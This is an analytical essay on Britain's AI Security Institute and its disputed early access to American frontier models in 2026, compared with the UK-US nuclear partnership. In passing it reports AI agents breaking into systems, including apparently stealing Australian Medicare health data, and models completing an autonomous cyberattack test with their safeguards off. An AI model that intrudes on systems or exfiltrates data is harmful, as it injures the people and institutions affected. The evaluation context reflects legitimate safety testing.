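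On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had reportedly approached OpenAI in June. Politico quoted an unnamed senior American official, who said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and neither company would comment.

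Unnamed officials from both governments described the request, so it is fairly well supported. The request was to delay British testing rather than ban it, but a delay could still make the tests much less useful. A developer can fix a weakness most easily before release, and a government that learns of a new hacking capability after release has less time to warn its hospitals and banks.

### Did Washington tell Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1?

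Two later accounts treat it as settled that the American request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British officials: LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Neither offers evidence beyond the order of events, and even that is uncertain, because Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before Politico reported the request, and nobody has published the date the White House made it. According to Stan, Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

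There is circumstantial evidence for the connection. If the anonymous American official was right that the policy applied to every new frontier model, it already covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to international partners, which suggests that it did not feel free to decide alone.

OpenAI's behaviour is harder to reconcile with this account, because it gave AISI an even newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about the same time. OpenAI may not have received the request yet, or may have ignored it. American agencies may also have finished with the model by then, in which case letting AISI test it would have respected the policy. Anthropic also had reasons for caution that OpenAI did not, and might have held a model back without being asked. Lutnick had shut down its best models in June, and it was in a legal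 battle with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

American pressure of some kind probably explains Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but it is unproven that Anthropic was specifically told to do so. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic did not explain the decision even to AISI.

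### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn its request. It credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, whom the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had brought into the cabinet as AI minister. Narayan confirmed the outcome in a speech in London the next day. He said Britain had been working closely with the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report.

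Britain wanted early access to the models, which AISI's reputation depended on, but the US National Cyber Director's office had reportedly asked the companies to make AISI wait. American policy seems to have changed, although the best evidence for this is a British minister's word.

It is much less clear that Narayan influenced the decision. The Telegraph's story appeared on the eve of his speech, and he had an obvious interest in taking credit, as Macmillan did when writing his memoirs. In the speech, Narayan gave a slightly different explanation, saying that a recent summit with King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together and secured the breakthrough. Burnham had also met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Any of these contacts could have helped, but no American document or named official has yet connected any of them to the decision.

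The administration also had its own reasons for the reversal. A series of break-ins by AI agents had made the security of frontier models urgent in Washington. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for developers, but on 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, treats the change over AISI as part of this softer attitude. As the administration became more worried about AI, it had more use for a second team of experienced testers. It had also only asked the companies to wait, so the request might have lapsed for each model once the American review was complete.

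Still, a general shift does not explain why the White House made this particular concession to Britain less than three weeks after the dispute became public. Officials who wanted more oversight of AI could just as easily have kept the testing in American hands, as they had reportedly tried to do in September. British ministers may well have made them aware that the request was harming an ally for little benefit, which would count as some influence. The evidence supports only the conclusion that British lobbying probably helped. The only sources for October 2026 are press reports and a speech, whereas historians can judge Macmillan's quarrels with Kennedy from letters and minutes.

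If Narayan did persuade the Americans, the technology link could have helped. AISI's tests are useful to American companies, and its staff know things about Mythos and GPT-6 that few people outside the developers know. Their position resembles that of the British scientists of 1958, whose knowledge made exchanges worthwhile for both sides. But nobody has reported that Britain threatened to withhold its findings, and a threat would have been foolish while it was asking for more models to test. Friendship, royal hospitality and a wish to avoid a public quarrel with London are at least as likely explanations.

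Like Macmillan in 1957 and 1962, Narayan was asking for access. He regained an arrangement that Britain had lost a few weeks earlier, a smaller gain than a new missile. Unlike Macmillan after Nassau, he did not announce a written agreement. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The University of Surrey researchers had responded to the June shutdown by advising mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A determined president could still withdraw access under such a guarantee, but he would have to break a promise to an ally, which he did not have to do in June or September.

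The dispute does not show that Britain was subordinate to Washington. Washington is not known to have asked Britain to change any policy in return for access. Burnham called for common international rules on frontier AI at the United Nations that September. Trump opposed such rules, but the White House still restored AISI's access.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December AISI published results showing that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyberattack test it had built. The test simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, an AFP report, GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours without human help.

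The simulated company had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the result does not show that an ordinary customer could have done the same to a real firm. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Both models had done original security research on their own, something its testers had not seen before, and the testers suspected that the models could do more than the test had revealed.

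Testing a model with its safeguards off requires more cooperation from the developer than providing an ordinary account, so OpenAI was evidently still willing to work closely with AISI after the autumn's dispute. The results do not show whether Anthropic was too. AISI said only that it planned further tests with models from other companies.

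## Whether access has given allies a say in AI governance

Early access lets British ministers learn about a dangerous model before the public does. It gives them no control over what American companies build, which tests a model must pass or how soon a company must report an accident. In October 2026 Narayan lobbied over Britain's own access, and even complete success would not have changed those rules. An ally has a say over the rules only if its efforts change the laws, voluntary commitments or international agreements that developers work under.

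Britain got its best result on AI rules at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed an agreement on the capabilities and risks of AI. Access to models can hardly explain the agreement, because leading developers promised to let governments test their new models only at that same summit.

### Two declarations that Britain did not sign

In Paris in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on the ethical development of AI. *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (mitk.am, 2026), an Armenian version of a London news analysis, treats this as part of a British tendency to follow the Americans in staying out of international agreements.

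However, the two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign. British officials said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The British explanation also suited a government that wanted to get on with Trump, who had returned to office three weeks earlier. The refusal doesn't prove that Britain was following Washington, because there is no record that ministers would have signed if Washington had.

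Better evidence comes from September 2026, when Finland and Norway presented a declaration on frontier AI at the UN General Assembly. It called for human control and proposed a global system of oversight. Twenty-two countries adopted it, but Britain and the United States did not. According to mitk.am, a person familiar with the British government's thinking said Burnham's team wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage might alienate the White House.

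If that is accurate, concern about Washington's reaction held ministers back from something they might otherwise have signed. But the account comes from one anonymous source and leaves unclear what ministers were afraid of losing. They may have been thinking of AISI's access, which the White House was delaying that week. They may equally have wanted to keep Trump willing to discuss Burnham's plans for AI, a reason that would also have applied to a government with no access to American models.

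Australia signed the declaration, although it belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and depends on American help to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Unlike Britain, it also had a grievance. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the assembly that OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and stolen health data.

### Investment, intelligence and defence

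During Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which came with promises of £150 billion in investment. The deal was reportedly on hold by July 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Press reports had linked the delay to trade disputes, including over British food standards and digital rules. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said in April that Britain remained committed to the deal, which suggests that the Americans had lost interest. According to Chatham House, British governments had expected closeness to Washington to bring guaranteed access to markets and frontier technology, shared intelligence, investment, and a place in top-level discussions for British AI institutions. If the press reports are right, the investment, at least, depended on unrelated disputes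 that AISI's work could not settle.

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. About two weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had barred citizens of the other four countries from using Anthropic's best models.

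AISI had probably tested more of those models than any other body outside the United States, so its findings probably contributed to the warning, although there is no public record of who drafted it. The warning also placed very few demands on developers. Its advice was for company boards to make sure that their defences would work in a real attack. Britain may have helped to shape a shared assessment of the danger, but that is less influence than helping to shape the rules.

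Burnham announced a defence partnership on AI when he went to New York on 22 September. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). They are to speed up delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities" and help protect infrastructure such as sea lanes and airspace. Stan points out in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) that Burnham gave no further detail in his speech.

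Both governments wanted this partnership, so it is poor evidence that either influenced the other. The partnership could give British officers a say in how the two forces use AI. But a small force that makes its equipment compatible with a much larger force's usually adopts the larger force's standards, as in Ashton's comparison of interdependence to a truck pulling a trailer. The White House could also expand military cooperation while delaying AISI's tests, since Politico reported the delay only two days later.

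### Rules made in Washington

The Trump administration has meanwhile been writing its own rules, mostly in private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the administration would show its new framework for evaluating advanced models only to the companies taking part. Under the executive order behind the framework, the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities is classified. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would be among the "trusted partners" due to receive advanced models early, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

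AISI's greatest strength is measuring cyber capabilities, and Britain and the United States had agreed in 2024 to develop such tests together. If the nuclear pattern held, British specialists would have been among the first the White House consulted. This may have happened in private, but ministers have not claimed that it did.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and that the companies would police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No ally signed it. British ministers had wanted independent checks on developers since 2023, and the Accord moved a little towards their position, but it lets companies choose their own auditors and does not subject them to government tests. There is no sign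 that Britain helped shape it.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main attempt to shape AI rules is the "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree in Manchester in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. At the UN in September he offered Britain as an honest broker. He pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each G20 country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

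Burnham set out the proposal to senior MPs on 30 November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

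AISI was to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

Britain openly diverged from American policy while depending on American companies for access. It promised global standards on the day Trump rejected them, which a government afraid to contradict him would not have done. The White House restored AISI's access three weeks later. Macmillan similarly pressed Kennedy for a test ban in March 1963, before Britain and the United States signed the Polaris agreement.

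Britain has been careful about how far to take the disagreement, though. The Greek news site enikos.gr, summarising a Politico report from early December, describes a British plan to seek agreement first on technical standards, which AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal treaty would come later, if at all, because the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Officials expected no separate session on AI in Miami and meant to raise the four guardrails in private meetings.

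Britain could have reason for this caution without being subordinate to Washington, because a compact that the Americans refuse to sign would leave out most frontier developers. The caution is harder to reconcile with Burnham's statement to MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. He and his staff were still working on the guardrails over the weekend before the hearing. A Labour MP called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, thought the guardrails needed a lot of work.

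Some of the proposal's substance comes from AISI's access, which lets its staff base standards on tests of unreleased models. A foreign ministry could not do this. But Britain holds the G20 presidency by rotation, and a country with no access could also put AI on the agenda. By early December 2026 the American position had not changed, and the negotiators' first substantial meetings were due that month or in the new year. If Washington adopts an AISI standard in 2027 that its own agencies had opposed, that will be the best evidence so far that access can produce influence.

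### Does European law give more leverage?

In 2024 the European Union instead passed the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models, if they offer them in the EU, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, all powers that AISI lacks.

The law did not get European officials access to frontier models any sooner. AISI received Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, European governments were still seeking access to such models for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, in early June. Within days the American export order cut that off too, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Privileged testing had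 put Britain about two months ahead of the EU before both lost access.

The difference makes sense because the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It gives the Commission leverage over a chatbot that OpenAI wants to sell to millions of Europeans, but very little over a model that Anthropic shares with a few dozen chosen organisations or that Lutnick forbids it to export. The Commission can't use fines to force an American company to export a model when American law forbids it.

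Market regulation still looks like a stronger way to gain a say over the rules than testing. A developer that wants European customers has to meet European requirements whether or not Trump likes them, while AISI can only report a weakness and hope that the company fixes it. But this leverage is over companies, and it has not visibly changed American policy. A British AI law modelled on the EU's would also give the administration another reason to complain, since Vance had already told Starmer that British attempts to police social media harmed free speech and American companies. Britain might then lose early access without gaining the EU's market power, because its market is much smaller.

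Some allies have a third kind of leverage. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, and the German Marshall Fund argues that no credible export-control regime for frontier AI can work without them. The Dutch, for example, make the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. A government can withhold such machines, though this would hurt its own exporters, whereas AISI would mostly hurt itself by withholding a test report from Anthropic.

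### Sovereignty as leverage

British ministers call their answer to this problem technology sovereignty. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, Narayan defined it as "a state's ability to have strategic leverage when it comes to a technology", enough to guarantee continued access to what Britain needs. In the speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), he said Britain should first obtain enough of the critical inputs, such as chips, then buy from several suppliers so that it can bargain with them, and finally make the most critical things at home.

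Kendall developed the idea in April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), which argued that a country with true leverage has to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture – an indispensable partner". She promised £500 million for British AI companies and a plan for AI hardware. She presented AISI, which had checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos, as one of Britain's real strengths. She also wanted closer work with other "middle powers" such as Canada, Japan and Germany, and insisted that none of this would weaken relations with Washington.

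The policy had critics on both sides. Saqib Bhatti, a former Conservative technology minister, said that Britain should work with the Americans "rather than trying to reduce dependencies", according to Shehadi in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*. Six weeks later, the export order gave ministers a good argument against his view. James Sullivan of the defence think tank RUSI told Shehadi that the United States could not be Britain's only partner.

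Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned whether leverage would be enough. In the March debate she gave an example of the theory. If Britain led the world in predicting the shapes of proteins, Google might be less willing to switch off a chatbot over Britain's support for Denmark on Greenland. She did not say whether she agreed, but the example shows the difficulty, because the government that wants to punish Britain may not be the organisation that needs British science. She also asked Narayan whether a large language model was a critical input and whether it had to be British. He replied that there was no "binary answer".

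Her committee's report on science diplomacy, published on 7 July, used the export order as its main example of what could go wrong. Two days later she told the Commons that the American ban was a watershed that "proved" there was a kill switch, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). She warned in Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain needed a realistic plan for capabilities of its own "or risk having its access cut off at the whim of its partners".

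The committee also wanted ministers to say which capabilities Britain must own, which they had refused to do on national security grounds, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Onwurah answered that China and Russia probably knew Britain's weaknesses already, while British start-ups needed to know where the government would buy. Her argument is persuasive for broad priorities, such as whether Britain wants its own chips, but weaker for a detailed list of the foreign services Britain could not manage without. Such a list would help an enemy, as well as an American official looking for something to withhold.

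By then the government's position had shifted. Kendall told the committee on 8 July that she would like Britain to have sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power, which went well beyond Narayan's answer in March. Ministers can also reply that their approach worked in the autumn, when the White House let AISI test new models again. But no one has shown that AISI's value to the Americans was the reason, which weakens that reply. In June, when AISI was as expert as it was in October, Starmer's government asked for an exemption and a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

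The Council for Science and Technology, independent experts who advise the government, took up the argument in a letter to Narayan in October. It warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with little say in how the technology is developed or used, the Cyprus Mail reported. The council called for more investment in skills, data and computing, and for one person in government to take charge of AI sovereignty. It also suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services.

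The government did not immediately reply. A public British model would almost certainly trail the American ones, and no British model could tell AISI what the next version of Mythos can do. The council allows for this by advising Britain to keep its access to the most advanced systems while developing some capability at home. A weaker model could keep a hospital's software running if the events of June happened again, but it would give Britain little to bargain with. The £500 million of new money from the Budget that Burnham advertised on 30 November was for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services.

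### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear partnership rests on a formal agreement, while AISI's access to AI models is informal. A president who wanted to end the exchange of warhead designs would have to withdraw from the Mutual Defence Agreement or openly disregard it. White House officials reportedly only had to ask two companies to delay AISI's tests in September 2026. But an informal arrangement can be set up faster. Britain waited twelve years for Congress to reopen the nuclear exchanges, while AISI published results on Mythos Preview about a week after Anthropic announced it.

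An AI cut-off would also take effect within hours, as the June order showed, rather than over many months like a Trident cut-off. In principle, an American president can therefore threaten AI access in a short dispute, where a threat to Trident would be useless. But AI access is less vital, because without it Britain would lose early warnings and useful software but could still defend itself with nuclear weapons.

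Ordinary users also have alternatives to American models. The best Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and anyone can download some of them. They are a poor substitute, since British ministers would worry about running a hospital on one, but Britain has no substitute at all for an American missile. AISI's testers cannot use Chinese models instead, because they need the particular American models that Britain wants to understand.

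The American government controls the supply of missiles, while private companies own the models. This ought to help Britain, because Burnham could telephone Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the same Saturday, whereas no prime minister could choose between suppliers of Trident. Companies also have commercial reasons to please a British government. In April 2026 Anthropic was planning London offices for 800 staff, and OpenAI was doubling its London staff of 200. That autumn OpenAI gave AISI its newest model, but Anthropic did not.

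But the companies are free only as far as Washington allows. When PoliticsHome asked Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, whether American firms could stand apart from their government in a dispute, she said it was "not clear". Since then Lutnick has shown that he can stop a company from serving foreigners and, if the report relayed by The Next Web is right, the White House has begun choosing who may use the most powerful models. Britain may therefore need permission from both the company and Washington for AI, whereas for missiles it needs only Washington's.

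Britain's skill in testing AI depends more on American access than its knowledge of bomb design did in 1958. British scientists had built and tested bombs during twelve years without American designs, so they had something to offer before the exchanges began. AISI now offers skill in finding weaknesses that a developer has missed, but its testers learned much of what they know by working on American models. If the companies stopped providing access to these models, the testers' knowledge would soon be out of date, and Britain would have less to offer in return for getting access back.

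Britain also faces more competition over AI than it did over nuclear weapons. In practice only Britain could qualify under the 1958 amendment, but no law reserves frontier models for it. ENISA had negotiated its own access by June 2026, other European governments were asking for theirs, and Lutnick lifted the order for everyone. This competition makes it harder for Britain to win special favours, but it may make a joint demand more practical than it ever was with nuclear weapons, because dozens of governments now want the same thing from the same few companies. Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise could help to organise them, though it would also teach Britain's competitors the one skill that has so far set it apart.
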